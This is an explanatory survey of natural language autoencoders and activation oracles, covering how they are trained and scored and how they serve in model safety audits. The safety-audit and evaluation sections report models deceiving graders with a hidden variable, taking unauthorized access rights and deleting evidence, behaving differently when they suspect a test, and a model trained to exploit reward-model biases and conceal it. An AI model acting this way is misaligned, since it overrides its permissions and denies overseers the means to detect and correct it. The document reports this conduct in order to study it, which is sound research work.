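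*NLA Models*, the download page for the versions Anthropic released, shows how much smaller this truncation makes the reconstructor. For Llama 3.3 70B, the verbalizer has 71 billion weights and the reconstructor has 47 billion. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures are 27 billion and 19 billion.

### Measuring the reconstruction

Training minimises the squared error between the original activation and its reconstruction:

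$$L = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

Here AR is the reconstructor. The first average is over activations from a large collection of text, and the second is over the explanations that the verbalizer might generate for each activation. The formula does not require an explanation to be readable or true.

The size of the error means little without something to compare it with. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore report the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

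$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

The denominator is the error from always guessing the mean activation $\bar h$, regardless of the text. If this baseline variance is 0.40 and the reconstructor's error is 0.12, the FVE is 1 − 0.12/0.40 = 0.70, so using the explanations reduces the error by 70 per cent.

FVE depends on the baseline. *nanoNLA gemma4 rl*, the model card of a small independent reimplementation, states that a different choice of baseline would raise its FVE by about 10 percentage points. In the example, the same error of 0.12 would give an FVE of 0.80 if the baseline were 0.60.

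FVE depends mostly on how well the reconstruction captures whatever varies most between activations. In the earlier handbag example, an autoencoder that stored only brightness had a low error but lost the handles. Similarly, an NLA could score well by describing the type of text and the last few words while omitting a small component of the activation that determines what the model does next. An FVE of 0.70 also does not mean that 70 per cent of the statements are true, or that the text contains 70 per cent of what the model represents.

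### The warm start

A verbalizer that starts as a plain copy of the model under study writes nonsense, because it has never received a late-layer activation in place of an embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found training from plain copies unstable. In some early runs, the text became gibberish even though the FVE kept rising.

They therefore give both copies a *warm start*, a round of ordinary supervised training. They cut snippets of text off at random points, record the activation at the last token of each, and have another model, Claude Opus 4.5, describe the text up to that point. The verbalizer learns to produce the description from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

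The prompt asks Claude to imagine a language model reading the snippet and to identify the four or five features most useful to that model for predicting what comes next, rather than to write an ordinary summary. Claude has to focus on what the model must be "thinking about" where the snippet ends. Claude describes each feature in about 5 to 15 words, with the most important first, and the final one must describe the very end of the snippet.

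In one example, a history of a Korean political purge breaks off in the middle of the name "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". Claude's description starts with the need to complete the name, then covers the shift from the arrests to the next day's cabinet meeting and the formal style of a chronicle, and ends with the unfinished word.

Claude never sees the activation, so it guesses these descriptions from the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their prompt deliberately leads Claude towards the kind of text they want and inevitably introduces unknown biases, which the finished verbalizer can inherit. To limit this, they took about 95 per cent of their data from ordinary documents, such as web pages, which have no assistant whose motives Claude might speculate about. They did not carefully study whether this helped.

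After the warm start, the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4. Throughout the rest of training, the explanations keep the same format as Claude's descriptions, which are a series of short paragraphs.

### Training the two halves together

The next stage needs no descriptions from Claude, only activations. Backpropagation can update the reconstructor but cannot pass through the text to the verbalizer. A slight change in the verbalizer's weights changes the probability of each word, but the words already on the page stay the same, so the error has no gradient with respect to them. The verbalizer therefore learns by reinforcement learning. It tries several texts, and training makes the more successful ones more likely. The reward for a text is its reconstruction error with the sign reversed:

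$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares texts written for the same activation. Suppose the verbalizer writes four texts with errors of 0.10, 0.12, 0.16 and 0.18. The mean is 0.14 and the standard deviation is about 0.032. GRPO scores each text by how many standard deviations its error is below the mean, which gives +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. It then raises the probability of the tokens in the first two texts and lowers the probability of those in the other two. All the tokens in a text share its score, so a false sentence in an otherwise informative text also becomes more likely in that step.

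Each training step runs as follows:

1. The program draws a batch of activations, and the verbalizer writes a group of texts for each.
2. The reconstructor turns every text into a vector, and the program computes the errors.
3. GRPO updates the verbalizer, treating the reconstructor as a fixed judge.
4. The reconstructor takes one step of ordinary regression, with the texts as inputs and the original activations as targets.

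The two updates use the same batch and do not depend on each other. Over many steps, however, the verbalizer and the reconstructor can adapt to each other, as the two generators of a CycleGAN did when they imperceptibly encoded a photograph in a map. An unreadable text would meet the training objective just as well if the reconstructor could decode it.

To discourage this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from the verbalizer's wording after the warm start. With AV for the current verbalizer and $\text{AV}_0$ for the warm-started one, training maximises

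$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(h,z)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\text{AV}(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,\text{AV}_0(\cdot \mid h)\bigr)$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their probabilities for the next token. Suppose the warm-started verbalizer, at some point in a text, gives "dynasty" a probability of 0.2 and a meaningless string 0.0001. Raising "dynasty" to 0.4 adds 0.4 × ln 2 ≈ 0.28 to the divergence, while raising the meaningless string to 0.2 adds 0.2 × ln 2,000 ≈ 1.52. Lower probabilities for other words offset part of both amounts. The penalty therefore discourages gibberish, but it may be no larger for a fluent false sentence than for a fluent true one.

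Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also apply a logarithm to the reward, originally because a few of Gemma's activations were far longer than the rest and produced huge errors. They now rescale all activations to length 1, so the logarithm is no longer needed for this. In informal tests, training without it was slower but produced much better writing at the same FVE.

Each doubling of the number of training steps raises the FVE by about the same amount. The finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Their explanations also become more informative during training.

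### What an explanation looks like

In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line was about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The researchers applied the NLA to the line break after "grab it", before the model wrote the second line.

In paraphrase, the explanation described the text as a playful verse, probably about a rabbit that steals a carrot. It compared the text to amateur poetry and to a joke whose second line reveals who the character is. Its last paragraph covered the line break and gave a hungry rabbit or a silly habit as examples of likely endings. The word "rabbit" had not yet appeared in the text, but the model then ended the couplet with it.

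The explanation also quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, but the text contained no such line. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for a general audience, recommends reading such explanations for their themes instead of trusting individual claims.

### Choosing the layer, the scale and the length

An NLA normally reads one layer, which the researcher must choose before training. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes a website where anyone can try two of Anthropic's NLAs. These read layer 41 of 62 in Gemma 3 27B and layer 53 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, about two thirds of the way through, as in the Claude models.

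The best layer depends on what one is looking for. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained an NLA only on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. They tried it on versions of the model that other researchers had trained to keep a word secret. For six of the words, the NLA revealed the secret more reliably from an earlier layer than from layer 24.

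The constant that scales the activation before it enters the verbalizer also affects the results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale the activation to a much larger norm than a typical embedding has. They suspect that a vector this large passes through the verbalizer's early layers almost unchanged, until it reaches layers that can interpret it.

To choose the scaling constant, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues run the warm start twice at each of several scales, once with the correct descriptions and once with descriptions shuffled among the activations. They choose the scale at which the correct descriptions lower the final loss most relative to the shuffled ones, because this suggests that the verbalizer is getting more information from the activation. As a rule of thumb, the scaled activation should be longer than about 75 per cent of the layer's original activations. They suggest that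 future versions learn a map instead of using a constant.

Without a length limit on the explanation, the verbalizer could copy the original text word for word. The reconstructor, a truncated copy of the model under study, could then recompute the activation from that text without any description of it. For Anthropic's Claude models, the limit is just under 500 tokens. The training texts are longer, so the verbalizer cannot copy them in full, but its explanations still quote some sentences. Bazzani and Mossing limit the explanation to 150 tokens and the text to 300.

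### What it costs

Reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B raised the fraction of variance explained (FVE) from 0.38 to 0.71. It took a day and a half on two machines with eight H100 GPUs each, or 576 GPU-hours, not counting the warm start. For Bazzani and Mossing's warm start, another model had to write half a million descriptions, one for each of five positions in 100,000 documents.

Using an NLA also takes a lot of computation. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to explain, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating 5 million tokens with a model as large as the one under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts, where they can explain only selected passages. The website that Lin and Chanin describe allows 120 requests an hour by default, each covering up to 16 tokens, so explaining the 10,000-token transcript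 there would take more than five hours.

Others have also trained NLAs. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* trains one for Qwen2.5-7B, using Anthropic's code and a fifth of the documents Anthropic used. *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* is the model card for Anthropic's own NLA for the same model. *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* is the model card for an NLA that an independent project trained for 800 steps.

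| Model under study | Source | FVE after warm start | Final FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (three models) | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | 0.3–0.4 | 0.6–0.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* | not given | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | *How robust are natural language autoencoders* | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* | 0.53 | 0.78 |

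The final FVEs are similar even though the starting values differ. Reinforcement learning added 0.33 for Gemma but only 0.09 for the retrained Qwen2.5-7B, where the warm start had already produced most of the final FVE. A final FVE alone therefore does not show how much the NLA learned from reconstructing activations and how much from the written descriptions.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* attributes the gap between the two Qwen2.5-7B versions to the smaller number of documents. The test data may also have contributed, since Anthropic's figure comes from its training set, half of which was chat.

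### Chalnev's cycle-consistent activation oracles

Slava Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method, under the name *cycle-consistent activation oracles*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues learned of it while writing their paper. They also credit the "Consistency Lens", a similar design that Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed in 2023.

Chalnev's version also uses one model to turn an activation into text and another to turn the text back into an activation. Training also starts with a supervised stage, followed by GRPO with a penalty on unusual wording. The activations come from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, and each of the two models is Qwen3-8B plus a small set of trainable weights.

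The main difference is the warm start, in which Chalnev's verbalizer learned to answer questions about activations and predict the surrounding tokens, rather than learning from another model's account of what a language model might be thinking. This avoids training on guesses about a model's thoughts, but gives the verbalizer no examples of a good description. Chalnev found that the texts it produced were mostly guesses at the words around the activation.

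Chalnev scored reconstructions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and reached about 0.8. This score can't be compared directly with an FVE of 0.8. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a squared distance of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.40. If the baseline variance were also 0.40, as in the example above, the FVE would be 0. Chalnev's layer probably has a different baseline, so the actual FVE could be well above 0.

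Chalnev also pointed out a problem with both versions. They reward any text that puts a copy of the model into a state like the original one, and the original text would do this best. Training therefore pushes the verbalizer towards guessing that text instead of describing how the model interpreted it, which is what the researcher wants to know.

### Activation oracles that answer questions

A researcher who already knows what to ask can use an *activation oracle*, a language model that takes activations and a question and returns an answer. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models without any reconstruction. A prompt might give the layer number, three placeholder tokens for three activations, and the question "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the first layer, the program adds each activation $v$ to the oracle's own state $h$ at the matching placeholder:

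$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The formula gives the added vector the same length as $h$, so activations from different layers are added at a consistent scale. An NLA replaces the vector at the placeholder instead of adding to it. Karvonen and colleagues also tried replacement, but it made the activations grow too large during training.

An oracle learns from examples with known answers. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million, of three types:

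- In some examples, the model under study has secret instructions, such as to talk like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about the assistant's behaviour. Another model, which can see the instructions, supplies the correct answers.
- Others come from seven existing collections of labelled text, turned into yes-or-no questions.
- The rest ask the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. They need no labels, so any collection of text can supply them.

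Adding more types of example improved most results. Training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B. By comparison, reinforcement learning alone took 576 GPU-hours for Gemma's NLA, although the GPUs were not all the same type.

The oracles also work on fine-tuned versions of the models they were trained on. On versions of Gemma 2 9B trained to keep a word secret, an oracle trained only on the original model named the word in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals.

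The drawback is that training requires questions with known answers. Nobody knows everything that an activation encodes, so the examples can only cover facts that are visible in the text or that researchers planted. For anything else, the oracle has to generalise. Karvonen and colleagues report that its guesses are often wrong, and that it usually answers even when it is uncertain because it was never trained to express uncertainty.

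A question makes such guesses more likely because it suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle why an assistant had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks. The oracle produced an unfounded explanation about brand names being easy to remember. Rewording a question could also raise or lower an oracle's score by 10 per cent.

An NLA's unprompted mention of a concept can be stronger evidence than an oracle's yes to a question that names the concept. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and an NLA's explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an NLA and an oracle each report Russian for 60 per cent of the activations that encode it. When an activation does not encode it, the oracle answers yes in 30 per cent of cases because the question named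 the language, but the NLA mentions Russian in only 1 per cent. A yes from the oracle then doubles the odds that the activation encodes Russian, while an unprompted mention by the NLA multiplies them by 60.

However, if an NLA does not mention Russian, the question remains open, because the NLA has limited space and is trained to prioritise whatever helps most with reconstruction. In that case, asking directly may be the only way to get an answer.

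An oracle can also add inferences that the model it is explaining did not make, as in the earlier example of Alice's country. In Anthropic's example, a model has detected several clues that a user is Irish without inferring that they are, and the oracle might make that inference instead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that an NLA is less likely to do this than a model that rereads the whole conversation, because the verbalizer sees only one activation.

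The two methods can be combined by training an NLA's verbalizer to answer questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with verbalizers from several stages of NLA training, and all of them did better than a model that had never learned to read activations. Starting with a model trained to reproduce the tokens before an activation was simpler, often worked about as well and took less compute, so they don't consider an NLA the most practical starting point for an oracle.

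### Newer versions

Several papers from later in 2026 address the restriction to one layer and one token. Bazzani and Mossing give the verbalizer 28 activations from the same token, one from each of layers 8 to 35. They also give it a weighted average of the layer-24 activations at all earlier tokens, with weights that the NLA learns.

The reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24, so training doesn't reward mentioning something from layer 12 unless it also helps to predict layer 24. Requiring the reconstructor to rebuild other layers too brought no clear benefit.

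They also tried giving the verbalizer the activations of 12 consecutive tokens, which encouraged copying. The explanations repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text on average, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens, without any explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64. This NLA reached about 0.8, so much of its score could come from quoting the text.

To reduce the number of explanations needed, Bazzani and Mossing trained another version on activations averaged over windows of 4 to 256 tokens. With windows of 16, a transcript of 10,000 tokens needs 625 explanations instead of 10,000. Averaging helps with anything that persists over a passage, but it dilutes a signal that appears at a single token. As the windows grew, the secret words became harder to recover, while signs that a model had made up a fact became easier to find until the window was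 longer than the invented passage.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that an NLA can be reused on lightly retrained versions of the same model. Reconstruction quality dropped noticeably only for the largest model they tested. They also used NLAs to explain the difference between a retrained model's activation and the original model's. For most of the models with a secret word, the explanation revealed the word.

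*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) replaces the round trip from activation to text and back with a supervised model that describes what an activation contains without being asked a question. This model did worse than question-answering oracles at first, but did better than them after further training on preferences between its outputs. A version with 4 billion parameters described activations from larger models better than verbalizers built from those models did, so a verbalizer doesn't have to be a copy of the model under study.

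### Use in safety audits

Anthropic has used NLAs to examine new models before release, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. It reports some of the results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model and describe how the company tested it.

The instructions for one of Mythos Preview's training tasks prohibited macros (small programs that automate steps). The model used one anyway and added a variable indicating that it had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA's explanations described this variable as a trick to mislead the grader, although the model's own output never mentioned an intent to mislead.

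Bazzani and Mossing describe two further cases from the system cards. NLA explanations suggested that Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes reasoned about a grader during its training, although neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned grading. An early version of Mythos Preview found a way to gain access rights it was not supposed to have, then deleted the evidence. The explanations described the deletion as an attempt to avoid detection. The deletion was visible without an NLA, but the explanations added a motive, which is much harder to verify than a claim about the text.

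## Testing whether the text reflects the model

A good reconstruction score doesn't show that an NLA's explanation is true, so researchers also check explanations for facts that the activation should contain, edit an explanation to see whether the model's behaviour changes to match, and measure whether explanations help an investigator. A verbalizer could pass some of these tests by guessing the original text or by using its own knowledge, so the tests need controls for both.

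### Recovering known facts

Nobody can list everything an activation encodes, but in some situations researchers can predict part of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tasks around such situations. In each, a language model reads the NLA's explanations and tries to recover a fact the researchers already know. For example, explanations often reveal a user's gender or occupation when the conversation contains clues.

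Scores rose during reinforcement learning for all three Claude models, though some gains were small. On a classification task, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83 to 86 per cent, so it already had most of that accuracy after the warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the activation may lack the missing information, the test may be noisy, or some information may be hard to put into words.

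The Opus 4.6 NLA did best on four of the five tasks, although it had a lower FVE than the other two NLAs throughout training. Comparing FVE therefore doesn't show which NLA is more informative when the NLAs explain different models.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model that could read the whole input would probably do well on all five tasks. So the tasks can show that one version of an NLA is more informative than another, but not that an NLA reveals anything a reader of the conversation would miss.

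Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested NLAs on vectors that no text had produced. They took word pairs with the same relationship, such as Athens and Greece, and Baghdad and Iraq, and combined three of the four activations:

$$h(\text{Greece}) - h(\text{Athens}) + h(\text{Baghdad})$$

If the explanations follow this arithmetic, they should mention Iraq. Across the NLAs for four open models, 80 to 87 per cent of explanations named the expected word, and almost none named the subtracted one. The researchers then kept only the analogies in which the NLA never mentioned the answer when explaining the third word's activation ("Baghdad" here). In these, 77 to 82 per cent of explanations still named the expected word.

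The explanations clearly depend on the vector, since there was no original text to guess. But a verbalizer that detected "Baghdad" and "country" in the vector could have inferred "Iraq" from geography learned in its own training.

### Editing the text to change the model

If an explanation describes something the model uses, changing the explanation should make it possible to change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with the couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, which Opus 4.6 normally ends with "rabbit". They took the explanation for the line break and replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original text $z$ and the edited text $z'$ into vectors, and the researchers added a scaled version of the difference to the model's activation $h$:

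$$\Delta = \text{AR}(z') - \text{AR}(z) \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the added vector is half as long as the activation. At this strength and above, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One new second line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

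The edit worked only about half the time, and some endings were incoherent. Replacing the activation with one reconstructed from the edited text, instead of adding the difference, had no effect on Opus 4.6. Replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained on the layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning. The Opus NLA may not read the layer where the choice of rhyme matters most.

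The edited explanation also contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might make the model more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it had planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt stated, in computer code, that even numbers earn a reward, and the user then asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, whereas without the system prompt it always gave an odd one.

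The researchers took explanations for the final character of the code and changed "reward" to "penalty". They averaged the resulting vectors over five explanations, added the average at that token, and repeated the procedure ten times. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector, and it always answered with a number. The edit didn't refer to any number or to the answer being odd, so it can't have worked just by making the model more likely to repeat a word from the explanation.

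This is good evidence that the reconstructor translates "reward" and "penalty" into directions that the model uses, but weaker evidence that the original explanation was correct, because adding a vector can also introduce an idea that the activation did not contain. Applying the same vector to a prompt without any reward would be a useful control. The behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

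### Predicting how the explanations should change

Some claims are about beliefs that a model may hold without acting on them. An important example is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test may behave differently in real use. In one safety test, a model is given information that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to use blackmail and did not mention a test, but an NLA explanation described "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

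Nobody can check that explanation against the model's actual belief. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore made changes that should strengthen or weaken the belief and checked whether the explanations changed accordingly. For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and generated an explanation for each. A language model graded each explanation for awareness of a test, and they counted a transcript as aware if at least one explanation tested positive. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the language model 97 per cent of the time.

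The researchers first compared the measured rate on tests with the rate in real use. The rate on tests was above 5 per cent for 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned being tested. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts from inside Anthropic (4 per cent), both about designing evaluations. Anthropic reports a rate of 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and 16 per cent on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding. The rate was below 1 per cent on conversations from Anthropic's public chat service.

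Second, the researchers changed the model's activations. They computed the difference between its activations for a prompt that mentions testing and those for a matched prompt that doesn't. Adding this difference raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered measured awareness on all six.

For the third comparison, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more natural. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted to identify it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on every evaluation, though several of the differences could have been due to chance.

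These results are consistent with the explanations tracking the model's belief, but the first and third comparisons also change the text. A verbalizer that guessed the text and classified it as a test, regardless of the model's belief, would produce the same pattern. This is a particular concern for well-known benchmarks, some of which the explanations mentioned by name. Adding a vector is more informative because the prompt stays the same, although it can still change the response from which the researchers take the activations.

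The percentages don't measure how strongly or how often the model believes it is in a test. They depend on the number of tokens examined, since a single positive explanation is enough to count. If every token had the same independent chance of a positive explanation, a rate of 26 per cent with 50 tokens would mean that only 0.6 per cent of explanations were positive. The same model would score 6 per cent with 10 tokens and 70 per cent with 200.

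The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, it found less awareness than was explicit in the model's output, partly because the 50 tokens rarely came from the few sentences that expressed suspicion. Even tokens next to those sentences often showed no sign of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

An activation oracle can give a graded result instead of a count. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) has an oracle choose between "evaluation" and "deployment", presents the options in both orders, and compares the scores the oracle gives the two words. Such a score would need calibration before anyone could treat it as a probability.

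### Helping an investigator

An NLA with uncalibrated percentages can still be useful if it leads people to causes they would otherwise miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Those researchers first trained it on invented documents about a University of Oxford study of *reward models*, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. According to these documents, all reward models share 52 biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

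The investigator was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could talk to the misaligned model and use various tools. To succeed, it had to discover that the misaligned model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models, not just identify the habits. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using rules that two researchers had adjusted until the grades matched their own on 22 reports.

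Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the investigator succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts when it had an NLA. Without an NLA, it succeeded in under 3 per cent, even when it had other tools for reading the model's internals. In a typical success, the investigator got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found explanations that described this as exploiting a known bias. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the investigator found.

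When the investigator could search all the training data, the NLA still improved its success rate. A sparse autoencoder did not help, with or without access to the data. But when the investigator could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, it did well without an NLA and gained nothing from one. It typically searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. With access to all the data, it tended to search the later training stages, which did not contain them.

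The NLA's success is harder to interpret because its verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the supposed study. The NLA's training texts did not include the invented documents, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the training drew out this knowledge. That helps an investigator, but the verbalizer might also mention the study when the activation encodes only a fondness for chocolate. Starting the verbalizer from the ordinary Haiku 3.5 would test this.

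### The case of the wrong language

NLAs have also helped with a fault that nobody planted. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes switched languages, as in the Russian replies to English messages mentioned earlier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied five conversations in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In all five, the explanations mentioned the eventual language well before the switch and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

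In the Russian conversation, the explanations mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. It seemed to keep treating the user as someone who was really a Russian speaker.

This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data, which supports the explanations but doesn't prove that these examples alone caused the fault.

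It is less clear how much the NLA contributed to the discovery. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described the behaviour in this case and three others from the NLA paper to Claude Opus, without giving the cause. They report that Opus could guess all four causes without access to the activations. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the guesses easier. A fairer comparison would give one group of investigators the NLA and another only the transcripts, before anyone knew the cause.

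### Recovering a hidden word

An ideal test of whether an explanation comes from the activation would use a fact that is absent from both the input and the verbalizer's training. The secret-word experiments by Blasi Núñez and colleagues (October 2026) come close. They used versions of four open models, with each version trained to conceal one of 20 words. The NLAs came from the original models, which had not been trained on the secrets, and the prompts were ordinary requests such as writing a story.

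The researchers gave the same prompt $x$ to the retrained model and the original, and had the NLA describe the difference between their activations:

$$\Delta(x) = h_{\text{retrained}}(x) - h_{\text{original}}(x)$$

Subtraction removes much of what the two models have in common, including their representation of the prompt. The remainder should mostly reflect the retraining, and it was enough to reveal most of the secret words.

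The most informative tokens came before the user's message, in the system prompt and the markers around it. Activations there don't depend on the user's message, so an investigator doesn't need a clever question, and the model doesn't have to write anything. But at any one of these tokens, an NLA usually revealed a given secret either nearly every time or not at all, so it is better to check several tokens.

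"Book" and, to a lesser extent, "song" appeared in the NLAs' explanations for nearly every retrained model, so finding either word is weak evidence that it is the model's secret. Most other secret words appeared much more often for the model that concealed that word than for the other models.

The researchers trained the NLA further by rewarding it for naming six of the secret words, then tested it on seven others. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of explanations that named the right word rose from 9.2 to 35.8 per cent. Mentions of the other models' secrets mostly stayed below 2 per cent, so the NLA had not just learned to list more nouns. For Gemma 3 12B, the share naming the right word rose only from 5.9 to 10.0 per cent.

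A general tendency is harder to identify than a single word. The researchers also tested three models, each trained on one of bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. A language model graded descriptions of what the training had changed on a scale from 1 to 5. NLAs averaged 2.67, compared with 3.18 for activation oracles and 3.55 for the Activation Difference Lens, a method that needs no training. An agent that could only question the models scored 1.80. The NLA explanations tended to begin with the format of a text, such as a blog article, and mention the subject only in passing, which misled the agent that read them.

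### Guessing the text instead of reading the model

Li and colleagues call information *privileged* if it is available from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. As described earlier, they found that a trained verbalizer did no better on factual questions than the same language model reading the original text. They then examined whether activations contain enough of the text to explain the verbalizer's scores.

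Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from Llama 3.1 8B's activations. An ordinary copy of Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructed text, without seeing any activations. When the text was reconstructed from all the activations of one layer, Llama answered correctly 64 per cent of the time on average, compared with 61 per cent for the trained verbalizer on the same layer. A verbalizer could therefore reach its score just by recovering the text and answering from memory, although this doesn't prove that it does.

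To separate the two models' knowledge, the researchers invented people with a home country, a favourite food and other attributes, and trained only the model under study on their biographies. In one version, the attributes fitted stereotypes about the names. The trained verbalizer named the right country for 72 per cent of these people, although it had not been trained on their biographies. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, the figure fell to 3 per cent. In a third version, with made-up names and attributes, the figure was 0 per cent.

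The difference between 72 and 3 per cent suggests that the verbalizer mostly recognised the name and guessed a fitting country. The zero result is harder to interpret, because the verbalizer would have had to produce made-up words it had never seen. A verbalizer might fail at that and still report familiar concepts correctly. The secret words in the experiments by Blasi Núñez and colleagues were ordinary English words, which may partly explain why NLAs could find them.

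Li and colleagues tested a verbalizer trained to answer questions and Patchscopes, an untrained method that inserts an activation into an ordinary language model and lets the model continue a prompt. They did not test NLAs, but their results show that a correct answer about an activation can come from something other than the activation.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) found the same problem in activation oracles and named it *text inversion*. An oracle learns partly by predicting the words around an activation, so it can answer many questions by recovering those words and paraphrasing them. For example, if a model has just written about modular arithmetic, an oracle could answer that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic without detecting any uncertainty.

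An online post on the same work, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, describes a test that rules this out. The researchers gave a model 25 maths problems, each in a complete version and a version missing essential information. They found 54 phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in its reasoning for both versions. The words were identical, but the model's state should have differed. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never identified the missing information.

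In another test, the researchers edited a model's earlier reasoning to change why it corrected itself, but kept the words at the point of correction the same. The oracle sometimes gave the new reason, but only when a keyword for it appeared immediately before those words. In one case, the model had checked that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and the researchers made it check the last digit instead. The oracle's answer reflected the change, but the phrase "units digit" appeared just before the correction.

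The post also describes a simple check, running the oracle without any activations. On topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them, because it was a version of such a model and had already learned the facts. Its training had apparently made it more likely to state them.

Oracles do extract some information from activations. When the researchers pushed a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected this before the model's text showed any change. But this task was close to what the oracle was trained on, and success on it doesn't extend to the harder tasks.

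### How much one activation limits guessing

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that their verbalizer is less likely to add its own conclusions because it receives only one activation. They also suggest that a verbalizer trained to reproduce an activation may report what a deceptive model would deny if asked.

Results from Li and colleagues partly support the first argument. When their text-recovery model received a single activation instead of one for every token, an ordinary Llama could answer an average of about 26 per cent of questions from the recovered text, down from 64 per cent. A single activation therefore leaves less room for guessing, but still leaves some. These inputs were also short. In a long conversation, a single activation holds a smaller share of the text, but it may still hold the topic and the last few words, which can be enough for a plausible guess about a motive.

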